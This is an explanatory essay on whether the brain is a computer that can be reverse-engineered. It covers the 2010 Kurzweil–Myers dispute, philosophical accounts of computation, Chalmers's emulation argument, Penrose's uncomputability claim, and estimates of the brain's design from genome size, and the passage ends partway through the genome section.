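# Is the brain a computer we can reverse-engineer? The dispute and its bearing on forecasts of human-level AI

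## The argument from the brain to human-level AI, and the dispute of 2010

One proposed way to build human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, is to reverse-engineer the human brain. This means studying the brain to learn how it works, well enough to build something that works the same way. The best-known advocate of this approach is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works at Google. He believes that the brain is a kind of computer, that scientists can reverse-engineer it, and that machines will match human intelligence within decades and then surpass it.

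In August 2010, a press report of a talk by Kurzweil set off a dispute between him and PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris. The dispute was ostensibly about whether the modest size of the human genome indicates how hard the brain will be to reproduce. But "reverse-engineering the brain" can mean several different projects, and the two men were often arguing about different ones.

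### Neurons, genes and bits

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when enough of them arrive together. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, which grow stronger or weaker with use. Neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes. The human cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and it handles much of perception, language and planning. *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, the press report by Ganapati that started the quarrel, gave figures of about 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses for the cortex, or about 10,000 synapses per neuron.

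The genome is the full set of DNA in a cell. DNA is a long double chain, and each link is a base pair, which comes in one of four forms. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as the template for a particular molecule, usually a protein. Other stretches help to determine when and where a cell uses its genes. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and a byte is eight bits. Since a base pair has four possible forms, it can hold at most two bits, so the three billion base pairs of the human genome can hold at most six billion bits.

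On these figures, the cortex has more than 30,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, so the genome cannot contain a simple list of the brain's connections. Neither side in 2010 thought it did. Kurzweil concluded that the inborn design must be fairly simple, since it grows from so little information, while Myers concluded that much of what matters about a brain must come from outside the genome.

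### The singularity

The singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a reprint of his 2005 review of Kurzweil, traces the term to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with popularizing it in the 1980s and 1990s. In a 1993 essay quoted in Morris's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Vinge expected the change to follow from the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought science might create them by several means, which need not include studying the brain.

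Kurzweil uses "singularity" more narrowly, to mean a merger in which people extend their brains with AI through brain-computer interfaces. TIME reports that he expects this around 2045. He expects human-level AI earlier, by 2029.

### Kurzweil's argument

The argument that Kurzweil made in print and in interviews between 2005 and 2010 comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain is a computing system. Its intelligence lies in how it processes information, and other hardware could process information in the same way.
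2. The brain's innate design, as opposed to what its owner learns, is small and repetitive. It grows from a genome that compresses to some tens of millions of bytes, and its main structures repeat a few kinds of module an enormous number of times.
3. Brain scanning and computing both improve exponentially, so that past progress is a poor guide to how soon the work will finish.
4. Scientists can therefore find the brain's principles of operation within decades, and engineers can run them on hardware much faster than neurons.

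"Principles of operation" here means the general methods by which a brain perceives, learns and decides, as opposed to the details of one brain. A forecast date depends on both the claim about the innate design, which concerns how much there is to work out, and the claim about exponential progress, which concerns how fast the work will go. If the design ran to trillions of lines of code, scientists might still be far from working it out after two decades of rapid improvement in scanners.

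Even the full list is not quite enough for human-level AI, because a machine that worked on the brain's principles would know nothing when first switched on. Kurzweil told Ganapati that a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone filled it with knowledge and trained it. The makers would therefore have to teach the machine as well as design it, and the size of the genome has no obvious bearing on how long the teaching would take.

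### Three books

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divided the problem into hardware and software. One chapter deals with matching the brain's computing capacity, and the next, "Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence," with reverse-engineering the brain. At this stage Kurzweil expected the brain to supply the software. In an interview that Econlib (2005) excerpted, he said that "to achieve the software designs, we need to reverse-engineer the human brain." He added that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year, and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and contains more than half of its neurons. He thought it conservative to expect effective models by the mid-2020s.

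The US National Academy of Engineering also took up this ambition. In 2008 it made reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges, as the computational neuroscientist Sejnowski (2010) recalled in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* Kurzweil was one of the experts on the Academy's panel, and The NESS (2008), the blog of the New England Skeptical Society, reported that he expected human-level AI by 2029.

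Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* centered the case on the brain's repetitive structure. He described the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers that all work similarly, and proposed that engineers build software on the same plan. The idea is appealing because, if one module repeats throughout the neocortex, anyone who understands that module and the rule for stacking it understands much of the whole.

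By the time of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI had advanced without a complete account of the brain. Large language models are neural networks, which take the idea of many simple connected units from the brain and most of the rest from engineering. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* connects them with the "connectionist" school in which Kurzweil grew up, whose members held that intelligence emerges from a complex but replicable web of connections between neurons. According to the summary in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), Kurzweil thought such systems still lacked memory for earlier context, common sense about how the real world works, and a feel for social cues such as tone of voice and humor. Engineers can work on each of these shortcomings without any discovery in neuroscience.

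Kurzweil's position in the 2024 book therefore differs from the one he defended in 2005, although the dates are the same. The brain is still a precedent for neural networks and the thing that people will extend, but engineers no longer need to get the software from it. He told Science Friday that he stood by 2029 for an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, and that it would probably happen sooner. This is a looser standard than doing nearly all human intellectual work, though Kurzweil tends to treat the two as arriving together. He also kept 2045 for the singularity. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, reports that he still holds to both dates.

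Anyone who uses the 2010 dispute against Kurzweil's present forecast has to account for this change, because in 2010 his forecast still relied mostly on the argument from the brain.

### August 2010

Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit on the weekend of August 14–15. Priya Ganapati covered the talk for Wired, and Gizmodo also ran her article. She began by writing that reverse-engineering the human brain "so we can simulate it using computers" might be only a decade away. She then reported Kurzweil's estimate, based on the size of the genome, that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told Ganapati that he agreed.

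In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers singled out one sentence in the article, "The design of the brain is in the genome," and called it "utterly false." He argued that a brain develops through interactions among cells and with their surroundings, which no one can work out from the DNA. He gave the example of two proteins active in the brain, whose functions biologists had learned by experiment because no one could calculate them from the proteins' sequences. The post was abusive, using "kook" and harsher words, and many of Kurzweil's admirers defended him.

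Some took Myers to be saying that no machine could ever do what a brain does. He denied this in an addendum on Freethought Blogs, writing that the brain is "a computer of sorts" and that he saw no problem in principle with replicating it artificially. He did not expect a simulator to imitate every protein, but he thought its builders would have to understand how the molecules work. He criticized Kurzweil's grasp of biology and called his timetable absurd.

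By then, the ten-year date was already being dropped. When MetaFilter's *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) opened a discussion early on August 18, its link to the article included the year 2030. The corrected version of the article, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), has "just two decades away" in its first sentence. It is otherwise almost unchanged and keeps the genome estimate.

Kurzweil replied, and Myers quoted the main passages in his own answer. Kurzweil first corrected the date. He wrote that he had said two decades, and had predicted that scientists would by then know enough to understand the brain's "basic principles of operation." He also wrote that he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He had cited it as one of several arguments that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists supposed when they said a comparable system would take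 trillions of lines of code. As another argument, he wrote that the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neurons that repeats about ten billion times, and that the cortex has a more complex module that repeats about a billion times. He allowed that the connections between modules also contain information, but saw "massive redundancy" there too.

Myers responded on August 21 in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He said "I don't care" about the correction of the date and claimed he had never made an issue of the timescale, which seems to contradict the addendum to his first post. His better point was that Kurzweil had given no baseline. Even if knowledge of the brain grows exponentially, nobody can say when it will be complete without knowing how much scientists know now and how much there is to know. He granted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays,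 but insisted that each of its neurons is also unique and that the differences matter. He also asked what the method was if not the genome, a question Kurzweil had left open in his reply. Myers saw no alternative to a "long hard slog" through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

Two days later Steven Novella, a neurologist, reviewed the exchange in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He took a middle position on forecasting. He agreed with Kurzweil that some technologies speed up and surprise people who extrapolate in a straight line, and he considered the Human Genome Project a fair example. But he thought Kurzweil had picked favorable cases, and that some problems get harder as researchers go deeper into them. Novella sided with Myers on the complexity of the brain, though he found him too harsh. He expected scientists to succeed eventually, and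 even to build an artificial brain, but declined to guess when.

### Three projects under one name

In his reply, Kurzweil described a project to learn the brain's principles. It aims for a general theory of how brains perceive, learn and decide that is good enough for engineers to use. Sejnowski compares this with physics, where understanding a new part of nature lets people build airplanes and radios. A machine built on the brain's principles could leave out much of the biology, just as an airplane leaves out feathers, and it would not contain any person's memories.

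Copying a particular brain, often called uploading, is a separate project. It would produce a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. This requires a map of that brain's neurons and synapses (a connectome) and a lot of information about how each part behaves. It does not strictly require full understanding of the brain, just as a scribe can copy a text in a language he cannot read. Kurzweil gives uploading its own heading at the end of his 2005 chapter on reverse engineering, after the sections on scanning and modeling.

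A programmer could also try to grow a brain in software from its genes, starting with the DNA of a fertilized egg and simulating the cells as they divide, move and signal to one another until a brain formed. This would require no brain scan, but the programmer would have to simulate an enormous amount of biochemistry, along with a body and surroundings for the brain to develop in.

In the article that Myers attacked, Kurzweil had told Ganapati that "the real objective is to understand the principle of operation of the brain" and that the point was not necessarily a grand simulation. Myers did not quote that remark. He took reverse engineering to mean writing software that simulates all the functions of the brain, and argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate the whole of development to get it. That is an objection to growing a brain from its genes, which Kurzweil had not proposed.

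Still, the misreading was easy to make. The article opens with simulation and cites an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, on the supercomputer required (at least 36.8 petaflops, or nearly 37 thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second). Kurzweil's remark about principles comes next, followed by his conversion of the genome into lines of code. A reader who learns that a million lines, counted from the genome, may be enough to simulate a brain will naturally suppose that the genome is the program.

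In his second post, Myers came closer to the project that Kurzweil was defending, and the questions about baseline and method are relevant to it. But he also wrote about building whole brains. He argued that even a generic human brain would not work if its builders made every pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex) exactly alike, and that a uniform cortex would be even less suitable for emulating Ray Kurzweil's brain in particular. The last point is true, but it is an objection only to copying a particular person's brain, which requires reproducing individual differences. Myers did not address whether someone looking for general principles must also account for differences between neurons. Novella, writing for The NESS, also distinguished reverse-engineering a generic human brain from duplicating a particular one, and he took Kurzweil to mean the generic brain.

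Onlookers mixed the projects up as well. *Making brains* (2010), a futurist's comment on the quarrel, cited Kurzweil's forthcoming book as a sign of growing interest in whole brain emulation, although the book, published in 2012, is mostly about the principles by which the brain works. On MetaFilter, one user asked why anyone would need to simulate proteins when idealized neurons might be enough. The answer depends on the project. A simulation of development almost certainly has to include proteins, but a theory of how the brain learns might not.

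Beyond the misunderstandings, a real disagreement remains over the brain's innate design. Kurzweil had retreated to the careful claim that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment." Novella, writing for the NESS, answered that there is no such brain. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself and the language areas need exposure to language, so experience helps build the system rather than just adding information to it afterwards. If Novella is right, the line between design and learning that Kurzweil's second premise relies on is much harder to draw than Kurzweil supposed.

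Myers and Kurzweil also came close to agreeing about training. Myers observed that a programmer who writes a perfect emulator of an Intel chip does not thereby get the video game Halo. Kurzweil had already granted a similar point, that a simulated brain would need knowledge and training. He expected the machine to learn what it lacked, as a child does, but Myers thought scientists would have to reverse-engineer that too, and he considered the job far larger than the genome could ever indicate.

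Of the three projects, the one Kurzweil had in mind is the hardest to check against a predicted date. Observers could compare a copied brain with the original, and they could see whether a brain grown in software developed. But Novella complained that "basic functions" was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any point, and that one might argue scientists already understood the brain's basic functions in 2010.

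## In what sense the brain is a computer

Kurzweil's first premise, that the brain is a computing system, caused little trouble in 2010, when even Myers broadly accepted it. Yet neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether the brain is a computer, and some of them think the question has no clear sense. Part of the trouble is that people use the same sentence to make at least four different claims:

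- The brain is programmable: someone or something can give it instructions, and it will do what they specify.
- The brain is universal: it is physical machinery that could in principle compute any computable function.
- The brain processes information: it sees, decides and moves the body by operating on internal signals that carry information about the world.
- The brain is calculable: a computer with a good enough description of the brain could work out how it will behave.

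A function is a rule that gives one output for each input, as multiplication gives 48 for 6 and 8. It is computable if some algorithm, a finite list of steps that a clerk could follow without thinking, gives the right output for every input. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this definition precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. He showed that a single Turing machine, with the right instructions on its tape, can compute anything that any other can. He also showed that no Turing machine can compute some functions. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Most functions on the whole numbers are uncomputable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, because all possible programs can be put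 in a numbered list, and there are too many functions for any such list.

Five familiar objects show how far apart the four claims are.

| | Programmable | Universal | Processes information | Calculable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes, within the limits of its memory | Yes | Yes |
| Row of dominoes | No | No | Only if someone uses it to send a signal | Yes |
| Tent | No | No | No | Yes |
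| Pile of electronic parts | No | Only after someone wires it | No | Yes |
| Weather system | No | No | No | Yes, approximately |

In the blog post *What is computational neuroscience?*, Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, compares a row of dominoes with a tent. When pushed, the dominoes fall one after another, so the row responds in a sequence of separate steps, rather like an algorithm. A tent responds all at once, with every pole and rope pulling on the others. Physics describes the tent well, but the description is a model, meaning a set of laws the tent obeys, and not a list of steps it goes through. Brette thinks the brain is more like the tent.

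All five objects are calculable, including the weather, which meteorologists calculate every day without considering it a computer. Knowing that the brain is calculable therefore tells us very little about how it works. Still, of the four claims, the usual argument for brain emulation requires only this one.

### Programs and programmers

In 2022, Brette replied to an article by Richards and Lillicrap with *Brains as Computers*, in an exchange about programmability and universality. Richards and Lillicrap, who work between neuroscience and AI, had proposed to end the argument over whether the brain is a computer by treating it as a confusion over a word. Outside computer science, people who write about brains tend to picture a computer as something like a laptop, which takes in data, follows a stored program one step at a time and puts out a result. Brains are plainly different, because billions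 of neurons work at once and the brain is always steering a body whose movements change what it senses next.

Computer scientists use the word more broadly, to include quantum computers and DNA computers, which hardly resemble laptops. Richards and Lillicrap argued that these machines share the ability, in theory, to compute any computable function, and that the brain has it too. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, given enough time. Networks of real neurons can also presumably do whatever artificial neural networks can, which in theory includes computing any computable function. So the brain is literally a computer on this broader definition, though it is nothing like one on the narrower definition, and the sensible question is what kind of computer it is.

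Brette objected to the words "in theory." Given an infinite pile of electronic components, someone could wire up a circuit for any computable function. The pile "can in theory" compute everything, but nobody would call it a computer. To make it one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit when a user asks for it. Brette concluded that a computer is something one can program, and he asked who programs the brain.

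The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the mind programs the brain, but this requires a mind separate from the brain, and few neuroscientists believe in one. Some say that evolution programs the brain. Brette replies that evolution selects among random changes and has no goal. Others say that the brain programs itself when it learns, but synapses change according to their own rules, and a cat cannot rewire itself to play chess. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, Brette applies the same objection, that the brain has no programmer, to a founding result of computational neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts proved in 1943 that a network of very simple model neurons can implement any logical function. The network can do so because the modeler picks the strengths of its connections. In a living brain, no outsider picks them, and they change along with everything else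 in it.

This seems to answer the argument from artificial networks, but it works less well against the argument from pencil and paper. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person working through a multiplication might "literally and trivially" be a computer. In the 2026 book he denies that even a person can literally be one, because people are not programmable. His earlier position is better, since a teacher who explains long division gives a pupil instructions that the pupil can then carry out on any numbers. But this skill is a small part of what human brains do, and cats live without it, so a reverse engineer can learn almost nothing about how a brain sees or walks from the universality of a person with a pencil.

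Programmability would help a reverse engineer much more, if brains had it. A programmable machine's software can be copied and run on other hardware, and Kurzweil's hope in 2005 of getting the software for AI from the brain seems to assume that the brain is such a machine. Brette thinks living things have no division between software and hardware, because an organism continually rebuilds its own structure, including its synapses. He compares talk of the brain's programs with the disputed "genetic program" in genetics. If he is right, the brain contains no program to copy, but a computer might still be able to simulate what the brain does, as it does with the weather.

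### Symbols and signals

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the American philosopher John Searle argued that people assign computation to objects rather than discover it in them. Digital computers work on symbols, such as 0s and 1s, but nothing in physics makes a particular voltage a 0. Someone has to treat it as one. Searle's example was the wall behind him. He argued that so many molecules move about in a wall that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the textbook definition of computation, the wall is then running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain might run. Searle thought the claim that the brain is a digital computer was too ill defined even to be false.

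The usual reply is that the textbook definition is too loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures. If we label the first and third "0" and the others "1," the rock appears to be running a program that prints 0101. But the sun causes the changes, and on another day, or in the evening, the same rock at the first temperature might never reach the second. A real circuit that alternates between 0 and 1 will do so from whichever state it starts in. Philosophers have therefore added conditions. Some require that each physical state cause the next. Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, requires that the physical state reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the symbol does. The rock fails this condition too, because its temperature reveals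 which of the two 0s it has reached, and the symbol "0" does not.

Searle anticipated this. He granted that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he held that somebody must still interpret the states of the remaining machines as symbols. He accepted the implication that ordinary computers are only electronic circuits until someone uses them. This is hard to believe of a computer that runs a factory overnight with nobody there.

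The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation without relying on an observer. Biologists can say that the heart's function is to pump blood whether or not anyone is watching. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is also a mechanism whose parts have functions. Its parts transform signals according to a rule that depends only on differences among the signals, not on what the signals are made of. One can build an adding machine from cogs or transistors, but a stomach has to digest food to be a stomach. The account excludes walls and storms because their parts have no functions. It also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 7 for 3 + 3, it has failed to compute the sum, whereas on some rival accounts it has successfully computed something else. Some philosophers reject the mechanistic account, including Maley in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the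 Mechanistic Account of Computation*.

If Piccinini's account is correct, whether the brain computes is a question for biologists. The pulses that neurons send one another are good candidates for signals of the required kind, since their timing and rate seem to matter more than their chemistry. But hormones and other chemicals also act on neurons, and it is less clear that these are signals in the same sense.

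Computing is also not quite the same as processing information. Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, holds that whatever processes information computes, but that a machine can compute without its signals standing for anything. "Information" also has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a signal carries information about anything it reliably occurs with, as smoke does about fire, and neurons in the visual system carry information about light. In the strong sense, information is meaning that can be true or false, like that of a sentence. Searle's objection concerns the strong sense. He argues that when someone sees a car coming, photons set off a particular series of electrochemical reactions that ends in a visual experience, and the brain never prints out the words "a car is coming." Many neuroscientists would agree and still speak of information in the weak sense.

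Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, has defended the computer view mainly for its usefulness. In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015), he first answers the common objections. Critics say that brains do many things at once while computers do one, but computers have become steadily more parallel. Critics also say that brains are analog, working with smoothly varying quantities, while computers are digital. However, most early computers were analog, and nobody knows for certain which the brain is. Critics also object that computers have no emotions. Marcus replies that the amygdala, which modulates emotion, appears to work in roughly the same way as the rest of the brain.

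Marcus suggests, in a proposal he developed with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, that the brain may work like a field programmable gate array. This is a chip with many small blocks that an engineer can set up individually, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. The brain may combine a stock of basic operations, such as storing a sequence or retrieving a memory. Scientists could then explain behavior in two stages, first showing how neurons carry out the operations and then how the operations together produce behavior.

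If the brain has a short list of basic operations, Kurzweil's project becomes far more manageable, because that list would be a large part of the "principles of operation" he wants. But this is a hypothesis, and Marcus's more general argument does not establish it. He observes that brains are not magical and that they obey the laws of physics, as airplanes do. This is a good reason to think that the brain is calculable, but it is true of every physical object, so it doesn't suggest that the brain has a short list of basic operations.

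### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009, a year before Kurzweil's talk there started the quarrel with Myers. In the paper that followed, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out an argument from brain emulation. He uses "emulation" for a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. The argument goes like this:

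1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "something" to mean a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He counted an AI as human-level if it was at least as intelligent as an average person.

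In the first premise, a "machine" is a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. This definition is broad enough to include a tent, and every other organ of the body appears to meet it. The premise does not mention programs or symbols, so a reader could accept it along with everything in Brette and Searle. Searle thought it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Those who believe that something nonphysical acts on the neurons must reject the premise. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical interferes with the brain in a way that no model could capture. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

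Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise. One is that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and can therefore simulate any machine made of them. This is a strong form of the claim that the brain is calculable. The other is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. The reason from physics, if correct, shows that emulation is possible but not when it will happen. Even a date as loose as "within centuries" has to be based on the record of progress, and here Chalmers is open to the objection Myers made to Kurzweil, that nobody knows how much remains to be done.

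The third premise is true almost by definition, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior alone. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block had argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers answers that such a machine would still transform the world, which leaves open whether it would be conscious.

The argument does not require the brain to be programmable or universal, or to process information in any stronger sense than the weather does. It also does not require anyone to understand the brain's principles, so it supports copying a brain but offers little support for the project Kurzweil described in 2010. Chalmers nonetheless took Kurzweil's forecast to rest on emulating an entire brain, and thought most neuroscientists would find it too optimistic.

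### Could the brain be uncomputable?

Calculability would fail if brains did something that no Turing machine can do or even approximate. The best-known argument that they do comes from Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, who developed an idea that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Lucas started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Penrose's 1994 version uses Turing's result about programs that never stop.

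Suppose that an algorithm A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Give A two numbers, q and n, and it examines what program number q does with the input n. If A stops, program q never stops on n. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it must itself be somewhere in the list of programs, say as program number k. In symbols, writing Cₖ(n) for what program k does with the input n,

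A(n, n) = Cₖ(n), and so A(k, k) = Cₖ(k).

If A(k, k) stopped, that would mean that Cₖ(k) never stops. But they are the same computation, which cannot both stop and never stop, so Cₖ(k) never stops. A mathematician who follows this argument knows that, but A can never establish it because A(k, k) runs forever. Penrose concludes that A did not contain all of the mathematicians' methods, and that no algorithm could.

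The standard objection is that the mathematician has to know that A never makes a mistake. He might be able to check a short algorithm, but one that captured everything a human brain can do in mathematics would be immensely long, and he would have no way to be sure of it. He could then say only that *if* A is reliable, Cₖ(k) never stops, and A could reach that conclusion too. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so an algorithm that imitated them faithfully would make the same ones, and the proof does not apply to an algorithm that is sometimes wrong.

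Chalmers also replies that if the brain is, as Penrose thinks, a physical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. The device would be human-level AI even if it were not a computer in the ordinary sense. This reply leaves human-level AI possible, but it would not support Kurzweil's dates, which depend on the progress of ordinary computers. Penrose's proposal also requires physics beyond current quantum mechanics, because a quantum computer, though faster at some tasks, computes no function that a Turing machine cannot.

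The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University reached Penrose's conclusion by different reasoning. He is highly regarded in the field and, as Miles recalled in her Noema interview with him, developed a brain-connected exoskeleton in which a paraplegic man made the opening kick at the World Cup. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013) quotes him saying that the brain "is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it" and that the singularity is "a bunch of hot air." He expects people to assimilate machines instead, which is fairly close to the merger that Kurzweil calls the singularity.

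In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that no Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain. According to Danaylov's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015), they rely on evidence from neurophysiology and evolution as well as on mathematical and computational arguments. Nicolelis repeated the claim in a book chapter, *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated by any turing machine* (2018). Dantas, in a review of *The Relativistic Brain*, describes Cicurel as one of the founders of the Blue Brain project, which set out to create a synthetic brain by reverse engineering.

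Evidence from neurophysiology or evolution could show that the brain is built unlike a computer, but this would not rule out simulating it, since computers simulate the weather, which is also unlike a computer. To establish their conclusion, Cicurel and Nicolelis would need to identify a process in the brain that affects behavior and that no algorithm can even approximate, and experimenters have not found one.

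Some physical processes can look like counterexamples because they are uncomputable in a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses two cases and doubts that either amounts to computing something a Turing machine cannot. If physics is right that quantities such as voltage vary continuously, almost all their exact values are numbers that no program can print in full. If radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of it will almost certainly match no program's output. But nobody can set or read a voltage to infinitely many digits, or use random decay to look up the answer to a chosen question.

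They matter even less for emulation. A neuron is warm and noisy, so the hundredth decimal place of its voltage probably has no dependable effect on what a person does, and a programmer can round it off. Where the brain behaves randomly, the programmer can use random numbers with the same statistics, and the copy will then behave as the original might have.

No record of a person's behavior could show that the brain is uncomputable. A human life is finite, and people can tell apart only a finite number of sights and sounds, so a finite table could in principle list how a person would respond to every possible history of inputs, with probabilities where the response is random. Any finite table is computable, because a program can look up the answer. The table is useless in practice, since even 300 yes-or-no signals as input would require 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable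 universe.

### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

The lookup table is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that a calculation can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A forecast of human-level AI depends on what is feasible.

Brette's example of a model that is not an algorithm shows how such calculations work. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell. They give the rate at which the voltage V changes at each moment, as a function of the currents through the membrane. A computer starts from the present voltage and moves forward in short steps of length Δt:

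V(t + Δt) ≈ V(t) + Δt × (rate of change of V at time t).

Shorter steps bring the result closer to the true solution of the equations. Brette remarks that the cell itself does not work the way such methods do, since its voltage changes continuously. The calculation still works, but it takes more computation as the steps get shorter and the equations more numerous. Even a perfect solution is of little use if the equations leave out something that matters in the cell.

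Chalmers's argument from microscopic physics can't be used to estimate how much computation emulating a brain would take. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take roughly three years to perform one operation for each atom. Simulations of molecules advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at each step, so simulating one second of brain activity would take about three million billion years. Anyone who hopes to emulate a brain must leave out nearly all of this detail and must know what is safe to leave out.

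Weather forecasting illustrates a further difficulty, which is that small errors grow. If they double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in 20 days, so forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require initial measurements about a thousand times more precise. If brain activity is similarly sensitive, and it may well be, no emulation will follow its original thought for thought for very long. Chalmers's definition requires only approximate patterns of behavior, just as a climate model can produce realistic winters without predicting the temperature on a given day in January. A copy that reacts as a person of that kind would react is good enough for human-level AI, though it might not satisfy someone who wanted to upload a particular person.

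Whether a computer can simulate a physical system closely enough has no general answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends on the system's dynamics, how much people know about them, the simplifications and numerical methods they choose, and the time and computing power they have. For the brain, the least certain of these is how much people know. If a neuron's influence on behavior depends only on when it fires, a few equations per cell may be enough. If it also depends on the state of thousands of proteins inside the cell, the model would have to be vastly larger, and most of the measurements it needs do not exist. The theory of computation cannot settle which is true. The evidence has to come from experiments on real neurons and from attempts to emulate small nervous systems, such as those of the worm and the fly.

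## What the size of the genome says about the brain's complexity

Kurzweil thought the small size of the genome limited how complex the brain's inborn design could be, and he estimated that design at a million lines of code. The genome's 3 billion base pairs hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil used 800 million, which is close enough because the total depends on which version of the genome one counts. He then compressed this to 50 million bytes, assigned half to the brain, and divided the resulting 25 million bytes by 25, his figure for the bytes in a line of code.

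### Checking the sum

Most of the shrinkage comes from the compression, and Kurzweil gave the wrong reason for it. In the reply to Myers that The NESS quotes, he wrote that "lossless compression" reduces the genome to about 50 million bytes because of its "massive redundancy." Lossless compression shortens a file in a way that lets a computer rebuild the original exactly. Programmers have written compressors specially for DNA since 1993, and none has come near Kurzweil's figure. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) reports compressing a human genome to 561 million bytes. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) reports about 539 million for the complete human sequence, at that time the best result on a public benchmark. That result saves only about 30 percent and is nearly 11 times Kurzweil's figure. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026)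 describes a newer program, built partly for speed, that still needs about 1.56 bits per base pair.

The genome is highly redundant, but compressors can't exploit much of that redundancy. A large part of the genome consists of sequences that copied themselves long ago, and each copy has since picked up its own mutations. A compressor can refer back to an earlier copy, but it must also record every difference.

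Kurzweil could have defended his figure of 50 million bytes better by estimating how much of the genome matters. Mutations in important DNA tend to harm their carriers and die out, while mutations in useless DNA accumulate. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls this a survivorship bias. Biologists can therefore identify important DNA by comparing many species and looking for sequences that have changed less than expected by chance. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* estimates from such comparisons that natural selection now preserves about 253 million human bases, with a plausible range of 220 to 286 million. At 2 bits per base, 253 million bases come to about 63 million bytes.

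Other methods give different estimates. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammals and suggests that about 13 percent of the genome is under some constraint, but only 3.53 percent passes a strict test for single bases. The table shows how many lines of code each figure would yield by Kurzweil's method, before he halves that number for the brain.

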